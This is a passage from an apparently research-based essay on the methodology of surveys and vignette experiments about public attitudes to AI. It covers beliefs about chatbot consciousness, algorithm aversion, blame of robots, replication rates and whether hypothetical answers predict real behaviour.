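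Most of the 67% had not said that AI has conscious experiences. The figure includes everyone who picked 2 or more on a 100-point scale, where 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly has no such experiences and 100 meant that it clearly does. Such a figure can hide very low ratings. In a follow-up with 410 Americans, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found that 57% picked a number above 1, but the median was 6. Even among that 57%, the average works out at about 37, well below the middle of the scale.

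A rating above zero doesn't necessarily mean that someone believes an entity can feel. In Ladak, Wilks and colleagues' study, the lowest-rated entity was a plate, with a mean of 3.6 out of 100 for pain and pleasure, so at least a few people must have rated it above zero. Nobody would report this as evidence that some Americans think plates can suffer. Some of those people will have clicked carelessly, and others may avoid the end of any scale.

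Counting is only part of the explanation, because the two teams also asked about different things. "Conscious experiences" is a broad phrase that a person could apply to a machine that seems to notice what users write, while pain and pleasure are narrower. When Colombatto and colleagues asked the same 410 people about ten states such as fear, happiness and guilt, the mean rating was 12, compared with 22 for consciousness. Their participants also rated only ChatGPT, whereas each of Ladak, Wilks and colleagues' participants rated 13 entities, which could include a toddler, a cat and a hard drive. A chatbot probably looks less capable of feeling when people are also rating a cat.

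In an earlier national survey that Ladak, Wilks and colleagues cite, 10% of Americans said, when asked directly, that ChatGPT was sentient. So the proportion who believe ChatGPT is conscious is 67%, 57%, 10% or close to zero, depending on how researchers ask and count. These results are compatible if most people think that ChatGPT probably feels nothing but won't rule it out entirely. For policy, it would be more useful to know how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. Dreksler and colleagues asked this, and the public's median answer was 67%. A typical rating of 6 out of 100 is far below that, although the two scales aren't identical.

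### Do the answers last?

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American nonprofit, has run since 2021, is the best-known series on this subject. In its nationally representative samples, support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. Opinion moved by only a few points at a time, even though ChatGPT was released during that period and hundreds of millions of people began talking to chatbots.

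Each wave is a new sample, so the steady results can't show whether individuals keep their views. Suppose every American had a 62% chance of supporting a ban each time someone asked. Every wave would show about 62% support, even though about 47% of people (2 × 0.62 × 0.38) would give different answers if asked in two successive waves. Converse could detect unstable answers only because the same people had answered three times. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that people who have hardly thought about AI may not give stable answers, and they recommend studies that follow the same respondents over time.

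The source of the sample also affects results about as much as the passage of three years. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis ran the AIMS survey on their usual sample of 1,099 people and on 1,510 people from Prolific. The two samples differed on 82% of the questions. Support for a ban was 66% in the usual sample and 57% on Prolific. That 9-point gap is similar to the 8-point rise in support since 2021. Prolific's respondents were more liberal, more educated and more familiar with AI, but adjusting for such differences removed little of the gap in most attitudes. Martínez and Winter, Dreksler and colleagues, and Ladak, Wilks and colleagues all recruited their public samples through Prolific, so their percentages may be several points off for this reason alone.

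Many people say they are unsure when a survey gives them that option. In the usual AIMS sample, 17% thought that sentient AI already existed, 45% thought that it didn't, and 38% weren't sure. When asked whether sentient AI is possible at all, 40% weren't sure. Someone who doesn't know whether sentient AI can exist is unlikely to have a firm view on how the law should treat it, though they could still reasonably want to ban it.

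Opinions about existing chatbots change easily. In a study that Ladak, Wilks and colleagues describe, people rated ChatGPT higher on both thinking and feeling after reading its answers to just three prompts. Over a longer period, opinions may have shifted the other way. The share who said ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experience was 33% in Colombatto and Fleming's study and 43% in the follow-up 13 months later. The follow-up also included a quiz in which ChatGPT supposedly gave advice, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

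Discussion can change opinions too, and not always in the direction experts hope. In 2003, the British government sponsored a public debate on genetically modified crops. As part of the debate, 77 people who had not been active on the issue met twice, with two weeks in between to read about it and discuss it. Their worries mostly hardened as they learned more. Britain already had trial fields of these crops, so participants could look at evidence about a real product. A group discussing sentient AI would have to rely mainly on philosophers' arguments and on forecasts.

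### What an unsettled answer can still reveal

Some political scientists think Converse was too pessimistic. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations on any issue, many of them in conflict, and answer based on whichever ones come to mind. A person who supports a ban on Monday and opposes it on Friday may have real reasons for both answers.

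Converse's own figures also fit this account. Suppose everyone's considerations lean 77 to 23 towards one side or the other, and people answer from a single consideration chosen at random. The chance of taking the same side twice is then 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because under both, just under half of respondents would give the same answer all three times. Zaller and Stanley Feldman instead asked people what had gone through their minds. Many mentioned reasons on both sides, and those who did were less consistent from one interview to the next.

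If Zaller is right, surveys on sentient AI are useful for learning which considerations people have, even when the percentages aren't useful. One consideration is that the machine might suffer, and another is that it might be dangerous. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, 59% thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. The same person can have both concerns, and so favour protecting sentient machines while wanting nobody to build them. *Should Robots Have Standing?*, an editorial on the legal status of robots, describes a Dutch study in which people's attitudes towards robot rights depended largely on what they believed robots could think and feel, now or in the future. On this view, an experiment that varies a machine's apparent feelings identifies a consideration that will matter later, even if nobody can yet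 say how many people will take each position.

Knowing what people take into account doesn't always make it possible to predict how it will affect their views. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites a survey in which the same cue in a chatbot's conversation made some respondents more inclined to think the chatbot was conscious and others less inclined.

The considerations may also change. In 2004, Americans sincerely told researchers that they worried about tiny cameras and self-replicating robots, but those worries had little to do with the products that arrived. The debate about sentient AI may depend on something no survey has yet asked about, such as the cost of protecting the machines or a court case about one of them. It may also depend on who takes which side. Liberals in Martínez and Winter's survey were somewhat more willing than conservatives to regard sentient AI as a person,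 but the two groups did not clearly differ on whether it should be able to sue. If a well-known politician took up the cause, many people with mixed feelings might follow their party, as some respondents probably did when they heard what Clinton thought of the Public Affairs Act.

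## Do the findings replicate?

Vignette experiments in philosophy have replicated better than most experiments in psychology. Experiments about future AI can also replicate even if many people have no settled view on the subject, because averages can stay the same while individuals change their answers. But the replications in philosophy gave the same text to new readers. There is much less evidence on whether a result holds with a different vignette, or with the same vignette ten years later.

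### The same text again

The main evidence is *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (Cova, Strickland and colleagues, 2018). Twenty research teams in eight countries reran 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015, and about 70% of the results replicated. When the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reran 100 psychology studies for a 2015 paper, between 36% and 47% replicated, depending on the criterion for replication.

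The 70% comes from a strict criterion. A replication failed if its whole 95% confidence interval lay below the original effect, even if it found a clear but smaller effect. Under a more lenient test, a replication failed only if its effect fell below the original study's interval. By that test, 28 of 34 studies (82%) succeeded.

The two projects chose their studies differently, though. The psychologists told teams to rerun the last study in each paper, but Cova and colleagues did not. They also replaced one paper because repeating it would have taken too many resources, so their replication rate comes from experiments that need fairly few. They suggest that experimental philosophers may also be more open about their methods, since the field is small and many of them know each other. In a footnote, they add a more cynical explanation, that philosophers may lack the statistical skill to get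 a result out of bad data.

Vignettes are also unusually easy to copy. Because the text is the whole treatment, a team in another country can reuse it exactly. Alekseev and Strobel (2026) make this point in *A taxonomy of AI experiments* about what they call conceptual AI experiments, in which "AI" is only a label and no system exists. They rate these experiments highest of four types for ease of running and repeating, and lowest for resemblance to the AI and settings that people encounter outside the experiment.

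A replication that reuses a vignette also reuses its faults. Anyone who reran Frank and colleagues' jaywalking study with its ambiguous red light would probably get the same puzzling result. Similarly, Bigman and Gray reproduced the Moral Machine's pattern only when they also left out the option of equal treatment. A successful replication makes it unlikely that chance produced an effect, but it doesn't show that the effect would occur outside the vignette.

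The share of people who give a particular answer may replicate less reliably than the difference between two versions of a story. Sytsma and colleagues describe a study in which 86 people read about a woman who steals a necklace in a universe where everything must happen exactly as it does. In that study, 66% said she acted of her own free will, but the share was notably lower when Cova and colleagues repeated it. The study used only one version of the story, so it had no comparison to cancel out the peculiarities of the sample.

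Reported differences between cultures have also replicated inconsistently. In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues compared 31 Westerners with 41 East Asians on a story about whom a speaker means by the name "Gödel". The Westerners gave the answer the researchers expected of them 56.5% of the time, and the East Asians gave it 31.5% of the time. Cova and colleagues could not reproduce this difference, but other teams have, including one that worded the question more clearly. With so few people in each group, no single attempt could settle whether the difference is real.

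Later work has not overturned the main findings. In 2022, a team led by Bence Bago reran trolley-problem experiments in 45 countries. People everywhere were less willing to sacrifice someone by pushing them than by flipping a switch, but it was unclear whether a subtler effect, involving the killer's intentions, held outside the West. Philosophers still disagree about how much such judgements vary. According to Sytsma and colleagues, Joshua Knobe has questioned how widespread this variation is, while Stephen Stich and Machery reply that he understates what researchers have already found.

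Nobody appears to have run a comparable project on vignettes about AI, and one would be hard to run for experiments that involve software. The economist Jason Collins reports in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that fewer than 10% of the papers he had read made their data openly available. Many also described their software in too little detail for anyone to rebuild it.

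### One vignette is a sample of one

Researchers are less careful about generalizing from one story than from one person. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for testing many people on a few words, then writing as if their findings applied to words in general.

In the invented hospital study, removing the nurse's approval raised blame of the AI system by 13 points. Suppose the researchers write 19 more stories in which an AI system's decision turns out badly and a member of staff either approved it or never saw it. The system refuses a loan in one story, reroutes a bus in another and marks an exam in a third. The researchers recruit 400 new people for each story. The 20 effects, including the original, are 13, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5, −6, −7, −9 and −11 points.

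The average effect is 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 4. The effect in the hospital story was real and would probably appear again with another 400 readers. But the results no longer support the general claim that people blame an AI system more when nobody has approved its decision.

Adding respondents to the hospital study would not have revealed this. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between scenarios, k the number of scenarios, σ the standard deviation of ratings within a group and N the total number of respondents, each of whom reads one story. As an estimate of the average effect across such scenarios, the result has:

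standard error = √(τ²/k + 4σ²/N)

More respondents shrink only the second term. With σ = 28, as before, and τ = 6, roughly what the 20 results imply:

| Scenarios | Respondents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 40,000 | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 400 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1.5 points |

Spreading the original 400 people over 20 stories does far more good than recruiting 39,600 others to read the first one.

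The formula treats the scenarios as random draws from a larger set, which they never are. Researchers write the scenarios that occur to them. If they try several and publish the one with the clearest result, the published effect will usually be larger than the average across all the scenarios they tried. Researchers studying existing products could at least start from a list of real incidents, but there is no such list for sentient machines.

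Although the average is near zero, the spread from −11 to 13 points suggests that approval helps in some settings and backfires in others. A regulator concerned only with hospital scheduling may still want the 13-point figure.

People's judgements of machines vary from one scenario to another. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues presented roughly 80 scenarios, telling some participants that a person had acted and others that a machine had. Participants tended to judge machines more harshly in accidents that hurt someone, and people more harshly in cases of unfair treatment. A team that tested only one scenario could have reported either result as the public's attitude to machines.

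Published experiments show the same variety. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 comparisons of how consumers respond to AI and to humans, from 76,142 participants. Nine in ten of the comparisons used text alone. On average, people responded slightly less favorably to AI (d = −0.21). But in the full results, the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting should fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of new settings would show a preference for AI.

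### Aversion to algorithms, and the opposite

Two of the best-known findings about advice from machines appear to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies in which people could tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Before choosing, some participants watched the algorithm make forecasts, some watched the human, and others watched both or neither. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

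In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds as advice. People revised their guesses more when told that the estimate came from an algorithm than when told that it came from other people. Researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

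Both results can be true, because Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no mistakes. Benedikt Berger and colleagues tested this explanation in 2021 with a single task. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but less on the algorithm once they had seen both advisers err. This effect disappeared when the adviser visibly learned from experience.

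Another team, led by Sangseok You, found algorithm appreciation in a series of five experiments in 2022. It persisted when participants saw a summary of the algorithm's past errors, but weakened when they saw more detail. So independent teams have reproduced both effects, but the results seem to depend on how people learn about the errors.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) offers a more general explanation, based on 163 studies. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). If this is correct, a forecast based on either finding depends on how capable people think AI is, which new systems are likely to change.

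The findings of the two reviews conflict on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to robots, at −0.83, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for software. The −0.83 estimate comes from only 13 comparisons, and the reviews drew on different sets of studies. It is not yet established that people dislike robots more than algorithms.

### Has the aversion faded?

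Zehnle and colleagues also grouped their comparisons by the year of publication. The latest papers date from 2023.

| Published | Comparisons | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 |
| 2020–2023 | 300 | −0.12 |

In the last period, people's judgements of competence and performance showed no detectable aversion (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still showed some.

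The decline in average aversion doesn't necessarily mean that the public has warmed to AI, because the experiments used different tasks and different machines. Across all the years, people showed aversion when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27) and none when it was a non-expert (0.01). If more of the recent papers used non-experts, the average would have shrunk without anyone changing their mind. A better test would give the original vignettes to new respondents every few years.

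Familiarity may still be part of the explanation. People usually judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a human's, but telling participants that algorithms normally made the decision in question has reduced this difference, and sometimes removed it. If so, an experiment run before a technology becomes normal would overstate the resistance the technology will meet afterwards.

More recent studies have had mixed results. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no general preference for answers from humans. But Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, reports that people still found health advice more credible when it came from a nurse, though the advice itself often mattered more than its source.

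Comparisons over time have another problem, which is that many of the older experiments didn't use a real AI. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which a "simulated AI" suggested ways to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. The researchers wrote its output themselves to control how often it was wrong. In another experiment, participants learned that an AI model was 85% accurate, but the predictions they then saw in the main task were right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed some of them.

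Logg and colleagues' "algorithm" only averaged other people's guesses. They saw this as a way to avoid deceiving anyone, but Collins doubts that participants pictured anything so simple. In one of their experiments, an "algorithm" estimated from a written description how attractive a person would seem to someone else. Collins points out that a reader in 2026 would assume that software had analysed the text. Nobody knows what readers pictured in 2019, but it must have been something different.

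If a repeated study gets a different result, the change can be hard to interpret. Suppose a team repeats a 2019 study using the same invented AI output and finds that people now follow the advice less. People may trust AI less than they did in 2019, or they may have used chatbots enough to notice that the output doesn't read like a chatbot's and no longer believe an AI wrote it. Researchers can check for this disbelief by asking participants afterwards whether they thought the AI was real.

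Using real AI in an experiment does not completely solve the problem. Researchers can reuse a vignette from 2019 unchanged, but a company may have changed or withdrawn the chatbot that an experiment used. If they rerun the study with a newer chatbot, both the chatbot and the public will have changed. To track opinion, researchers could save the original chatbot's answers and show the same ones each time, although those answers would gradually become dated.

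### Blaming a robot and blaming a person

Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) published the first direct comparison of how people blame humans and robots for the same choice. In two online experiments, 316 people read about a runaway train in a mine. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot could let the train kill four miners or divert it to kill one. People expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

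Malle and colleagues found the pattern again in 2016, but only when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot rather than a humanlike one. Most readers of the original text had probably imagined a mechanical robot. If the robots that go on sale look more human, the original result could be a poor guide to how people will react to them, even if it replicates perfectly.

The effect also seemed at first to be absent in Japan, where Takanori Komatsu reported in 2016 that students applied the same moral norms to humans and robots. In 2021, Komatsu, Malle and Matthias Scheutz compared Japanese and American participants more carefully and found that both groups blamed the robot more than the human for failing to act. The earlier result may reflect the particular students who took part more than Japanese people in general.

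The pattern changed when Malle and colleagues used a different story in 2019. They asked people to judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system that had to decide whether to strike a terrorist compound and risk killing a child. People blamed the pilot less for launching the missile than for cancelling the strike, apparently because a pilot who launches is acting within a chain of command. They did not make the same allowance for the machines. In the mine story, people had blamed the human more for acting, so these experiments don't support a simple rule that people blame machines for doing too little.

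### Which effects have independent support

The table covers the main effects discussed so far. A team counts as independent here if it shares no members with the original one.

| Effect | Repeated by an independent team? |
|---|---|
| The Moral Machine's preferences under forced choice | Yes, by Bigman and Gray |
| People rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err | Yes, by Berger and colleagues, though You and colleagues found no drop when participants saw only a summary of its errors |
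| People follow a numerical estimate more when they think it comes from an algorithm | Yes, by You and colleagues |
| People blame a robot more than a human for not sacrificing one to save four | Mostly by teams that include Malle; Komatsu's own study with Japanese students found no difference in norms |
| Describing one AI as autonomous makes AI in general seem more harmful | No; one team found it in three experiments |
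| Expressing emotions makes it seem more wrong to harm an artificial being | Not with the same design; one conjoint experiment |
| An AI gets more blame when it chooses the means of a crime | No; one experiment |
| Learning that there are no safeguards reduces support for AI with subjective experience | No; one experiment, with separate samples of researchers and the public |

The best-supported effects concern cars and advice, where researchers could write about products that existed or nearly existed. Findings about the rights of sentient machines, or about liability for an AI that chooses its own methods, mostly come from one team using one or two stories. These experiments would be inexpensive to repeat, since Dreksler and colleagues' safeguards experiment needed only a few sentences and fewer than 800 members of the public. A second team could test the same effect across 20 different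 companies and machines with the same number of people.

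## Do answers to hypothetical questions predict behaviour?

An effect that replicates in every survey may still disappear when people have something at stake. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) reports that, in a review of 441 vignette experiments, 45% aimed to approximate actual behaviour. Few teams have checked vignette answers against real choices, and nearly all of those checks come from outside AI.

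The checks test three different things. The first is whether the share of people who do something matches the share who said they would, so that if 60% said yes, about 60% do it. The second is whether the same features matter about as much in reality as in the survey. The third is whether each person does what they said they would.

A survey can correctly predict how many people will do something without predicting which people will. Suppose 60 of 100 patients say they would let a robot take their blood, and 60 later do. The survey got the total right, but if only 36 of the 60 who let the robot take their blood had said they would, it was useless for predicting who would agree, because 36 is the number expected by chance (60% of 60). A survey can also overstate support for every version of a vignette and still correctly measure the differences between versions, as long as it overstates support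 by the same amount in each.

### Swiss votes on who becomes a citizen

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. This was close to a vignette experiment with real consequences. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared the votes with a survey they ran in 2014 (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, 2015). They recruited 1,979 citizens at random from the same municipalities, but analysed only those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

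In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of five survey designs and compared 21 effects from each design with those in the real votes. They later gave one of the designs to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

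| How respondents saw the applicants | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in a table, accept or reject each | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two in short paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One in a short paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| Two in a table, choose one | 4 points | 21 points | Not possible |
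| Two in a table, choose one (students and staff) | 7 points | 28 points | Not possible |

The best design reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The other designs were less accurate than their average errors suggest, because most of the real effects were close to zero. The single-paragraph design missed by only 4 points on average but showed no clear effect of origin. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded that Swiss voters didn't discriminate. This design also most resembled the voters' leaflets, and it is probably the one social scientists use most.

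Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that respondents took the task more seriously when they could compare two applicants. If someone accepts everyone, their answers can't vary with the applicants' features, which shrinks every measured effect, just as careless answers do. Some respondents may sincerely have wanted to accept everyone, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the designs, so the format raised the share from 56% to 72%.

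The university sample's answers were quite different, with no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but a 10-point penalty for Germans. These may have been the true views of people at a university in Zurich, but they were a poor guide to how the municipalities had voted.

No design correctly predicted the share of applicants that voters would reject. The otherwise best design implied that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants, when the real figure was 37%. The forced-choice designs came closest, at 50%, but only because respondents had to reject one applicant in every pair. Later researchers sometimes overlook this failure. *International climate adaptation assistance*, another Swiss survey experiment, cites validation work as showing that the conjoint method "closely replicates the outcomes in popular votes". The citizenship study supports that statement for the effects of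 an applicant's attributes, but not for how many applicants voters accept. It also couldn't compare individuals' answers with their own votes, because the ballots were secret.

Hainmueller and colleagues consider their comparison a hard test because more than ten years separated the votes from the survey and respondents might have hidden their prejudices. But it was easy in other ways. Respondents had made the same kind of choice before and saw the same facts that voters had seen. Voting was private and required almost nothing of each voter. Other surveys also suggest that attitudes to immigration in these municipalities stayed fairly stable between the votes and the survey.

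### Recruiters in a survey and at work

Forster and Neugebauer found the opposite pattern among German recruiters, whose survey answers roughly matched their real behaviour in overall level but not in the effects of applicants' characteristics. They sent 3,002 made-up applications for real apprenticeships, one to each company. Eight weeks later, they invited the same employers to judge nearly identical profiles in an online survey, without telling them about the earlier applications. The 480 employers who completed it judged eight profiles each.

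The real applications led to an invitation to an interview or assessment 54% of the time, compared with 59% in the survey. The survey also included applicants with a lower school certificate, who pulled its average down, so the gap on comparable applicants was slightly larger. A Turkish name reduced the chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points but made no difference in the survey.

Recruiters could have been hiding a prejudice in the survey, since discrimination by ethnic origin is illegal. But the survey also failed to predict how they treated applicants who had dropped out of a degree, a subject on which they had no need to be embarrassed. In the survey, these applicants did 5 points worse than those who had never started a degree. In reality they did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

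Forster and Neugebauer tested whether some respondents' answers predicted real hiring behaviour better than others'. They looked at people with little tendency to present themselves favourably, people who took longer over each profile, and people who were solely responsible for hiring. None of these groups gave more accurate answers. Accuracy also didn't improve when the real applications were limited to employers who had answered the survey.

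This result is hard to dismiss because the respondents were experienced and the materials were realistic. Recruiters may discriminate when they skim a pile of applications on a busy day, but not when they carefully evaluate eight profiles for a study. Another possible explanation is that inviting someone to an interview takes up a firm's time and money. Forster and Neugebauer speculate that vignettes may work better for decisions that require little of either, such as whether to forward an email.

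### Do individuals do what they said?

To test whether answers predict an individual's behaviour, researchers have to record what the same people say and what they later do. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) did this in Hungary in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*. In May 2022, respondents read about imaginary studies that would collect their social media data and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to take part. Nine months later, they received a real request. Of the 769 eligible people, 62% consented and 21% donated their data.

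The correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28, so willingness accounted for about 8% of the variation in who donated. The answers were still somewhat informative, since 34.7% of people whose rating was 10 donated, compared with 7.7% of those whose rating was 0. But predicting that everyone in the first group would donate would have been wrong for about two-thirds of them.

The traits that predicted whether people said they would take part differed from those that predicted whether they donated their data. People who scored high on the personality trait of openness were much more likely to say they would take part, but no more likely to donate. Education had no clear effect on willingness, but the estimated chance of donating rose from under 10% for the least educated to over 30% for university graduates. This is probably because donors had to download files from Facebook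 and Google in the right format and upload them to another site. About a quarter of the sample gave up at that stage. People who only imagine the request mainly consider whether they would mind sharing their data, and may not think about how difficult the task would be.

These predictors are traits of the respondents, whereas the vignettes varied features of the request. In the original experiment, payment had the largest effect on willingness, but Kmetty and Stefkovics didn't test whether it had the same effect on real donations. Their study is therefore strong evidence against using vignettes to predict which people will act, and weaker evidence against the effects that vignette experiments usually report.

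The long delay probably weakened the link between people's answers and their behaviour, and the real request also contained more information than the vignettes. Another team asked people to donate Facebook data immediately after a survey. About 80% were willing and only about a third succeeded, but fairly similar traits predicted willingness and donation.

Intentions can predict behaviour much better when the choice is familiar and easy. *Single-Target Implicit Association Tests (ST-IAT) Predict Voting Behavior*, a study of Swiss referendums, cites a pretest in which voting intentions correlated with actual votes at 0.81, accounting for about 66% of the variation in votes.

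### When acting is costly

Economists often study hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do, with surveys that ask how much people would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. People in these surveys overstate what they would pay by up to a factor of three on average, according to research cited in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025).

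People underestimate the trouble of doing something as well as the expense. In a survey of 1,897 rural households in three parts of China, respondents read about a man who leaves his village to find work and returns to find that the village has given his land to someone else. Nearly half said that in his place they would petition the government, and more than a third said they would go to court. Among respondents who had been through such a dispute, fewer than a third had petitioned and 10% had gone to court.

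The researchers also asked why people would not take action, or had not. In the imaginary case, 3% of respondents said the other side was too powerful, compared with 27% in real disputes. More respondents cited lack of knowledge in the imaginary case (24%) than in real disputes (9%). The vignette didn't mention how powerful Mr Chen was, and few respondents seem to have imagined that he might have friends in local government.

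As a result, the survey gave a misleading picture of who takes action. Family connections to officials made people more likely to act in real disputes but not in the imaginary one. Knowing the law predicted action in the imaginary dispute but had no clear effect in real ones. Only 208 households had experienced a real land dispute, so these estimates are rough, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the difference for legal knowledge was due to chance. Like the Hungarian study, this one compared respondents' traits, not features of the story.

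### Moral ratings and real choices

Answers to vignettes differ from behaviour partly because researchers ask about morality and then draw conclusions about choices. Chlond and colleagues separated moral judgements from choices using a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Its organisers could send every household a letter about what it would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside every refrigerator, or randomly assign households to one or the other to see which worked better.

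Only 39% of respondents picked the randomised trial as the morally most appropriate option. When the researchers asked others what they would choose if the decision were theirs, 61% picked the trial. Another 500 people made the choice for real, knowing that one randomly selected answer would determine what happened to 200 households. Of these 500 people, 72% chose the trial.

Two-thirds of the 33-point gap therefore comes from asking a moral question instead of asking for a choice. The remaining 11 points could be due to chance, and Chlond and colleagues conclude that hypothetical bias was limited. But only about 65 people answered each hypothetical version of the refrigerator question, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Unlike the hypothetical choice, the real one also included the option of changing nothing and gave participants a chance to earn money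 from what the trial revealed.

Many of the driverless-car studies ask what would be moral or what a car should do. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approved morally of cars they were reluctant to buy. In the refrigerator study, people chose an option that many considered less moral than the alternatives. Moral ratings therefore can't serve as an upper or lower limit on the share of people who will choose something.

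Researchers can't test deadly dilemmas with real victims, so Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice. Students at a Belgian university saw one cage with five mice and another with one. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that they were told would redirect a painful electric shock from the five to the one. The machine never delivered a shock. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% left the button alone. Among 83 others who only read about the situation, 34% said they would leave it alone.

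The students who faced the real cages had already judged ten standard moral dilemmas. Their judgements didn't detectably predict whether they pressed the button, but they did predict how much doubt and discomfort the students felt. Bostyn and colleagues' conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour was probably too strong. Only about 30 students didn't press the button, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The real choice was also partly hypothetical, because students were on average 55% sure that no shock would follow.

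*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later study with 794 participants and real shocks to people, found that answers to hypothetical dilemmas did moderately predict choices. Bostyn, one of its researchers, calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. After watching the shocks, participants faced the same decision again, and about a third changed their choice, mostly to share the pain more equally. Standard dilemmas leave out earlier events, so they can't capture a motive like this.

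The direction of the error varies too. People were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when the mice were real. In a 2012 study that Bostyn and colleagues describe, people were also more willing to harm others for money than their hypothetical answers suggested, which reflects much worse on them. Making the setting more familiar can even reverse an effect, as Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) found in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* for how a person's role in a trolley problem affects what others think that person ought to do.

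### Online workers in place of judges

Researchers may also give vignettes to the wrong people. Many American courts give judges risk scores, which are algorithmic estimates of how likely a defendant is to, for example, commit another crime. To study how these scores influence decisions, computer scientists have shown them to online workers, usually on Mechanical Turk, with short case descriptions and asked what should happen to the defendant. In *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges*, Lurie and Mulligan (2020) argue that such studies reveal little about what judges do.

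Judges have legal training, professional duties and a position in an organisation, all of which affect how they use a risk score. They may also have aims that the score doesn't reflect. For instance, judges are consistently lenient when sentencing defendants aged 23 or under, even though youth is used in risk scores as a strong predictor of future arrest. A study that measures only how accurately people predict crime would count this leniency as a mistake, but judges may believe that young people deserve another chance.

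Even real judges may respond to vignettes differently from how they act in court. Lurie and Mulligan cite a 1975 study in which judges read short case histories and took account of factors such as a defendant's criminal record. When the same judges set bail in court, they almost always followed the district attorney's recommendation. Someone who had seen only the vignette responses would have overestimated how much the judges weighed the facts for themselves.

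Lurie and Mulligan argue from existing research and don't compare workers with judges on the same cases. Chlond and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind in the refrigerator study, and professionals and the public chose similarly. Of 75 policymakers and welfare practitioners, 67% chose the randomised trial, compared with 72% of the public, although the margin of error for such a small sample is about 11 points. Both groups were making an unusual, one-off decision with the same information. Laypeople are a poorer substitute for professionals when the real decision depends on training or workplace routine, as it does for a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnostic system. But they are the right people to ask about whom the public would blame for the system's mistake.

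### Which conditions favour prediction

Forster and Neugebauer found that answers predicted behaviour no better when the topic was less sensitive or when respondents were more candid and careful. For most other conditions that might affect prediction, the best available guide is a comparison of the few existing studies. The table lists three of them alongside two decisions that researchers might use a vignette about future AI to predict.

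| Condition | Swiss citizenship votes | German hiring | Hungarian data donation | Vote on a future AI law | Purchase of a future AI product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents are the people who decide | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| They have made such a choice before | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| The text gives the facts they will have | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
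| Acting costs them little | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| They decide in private | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

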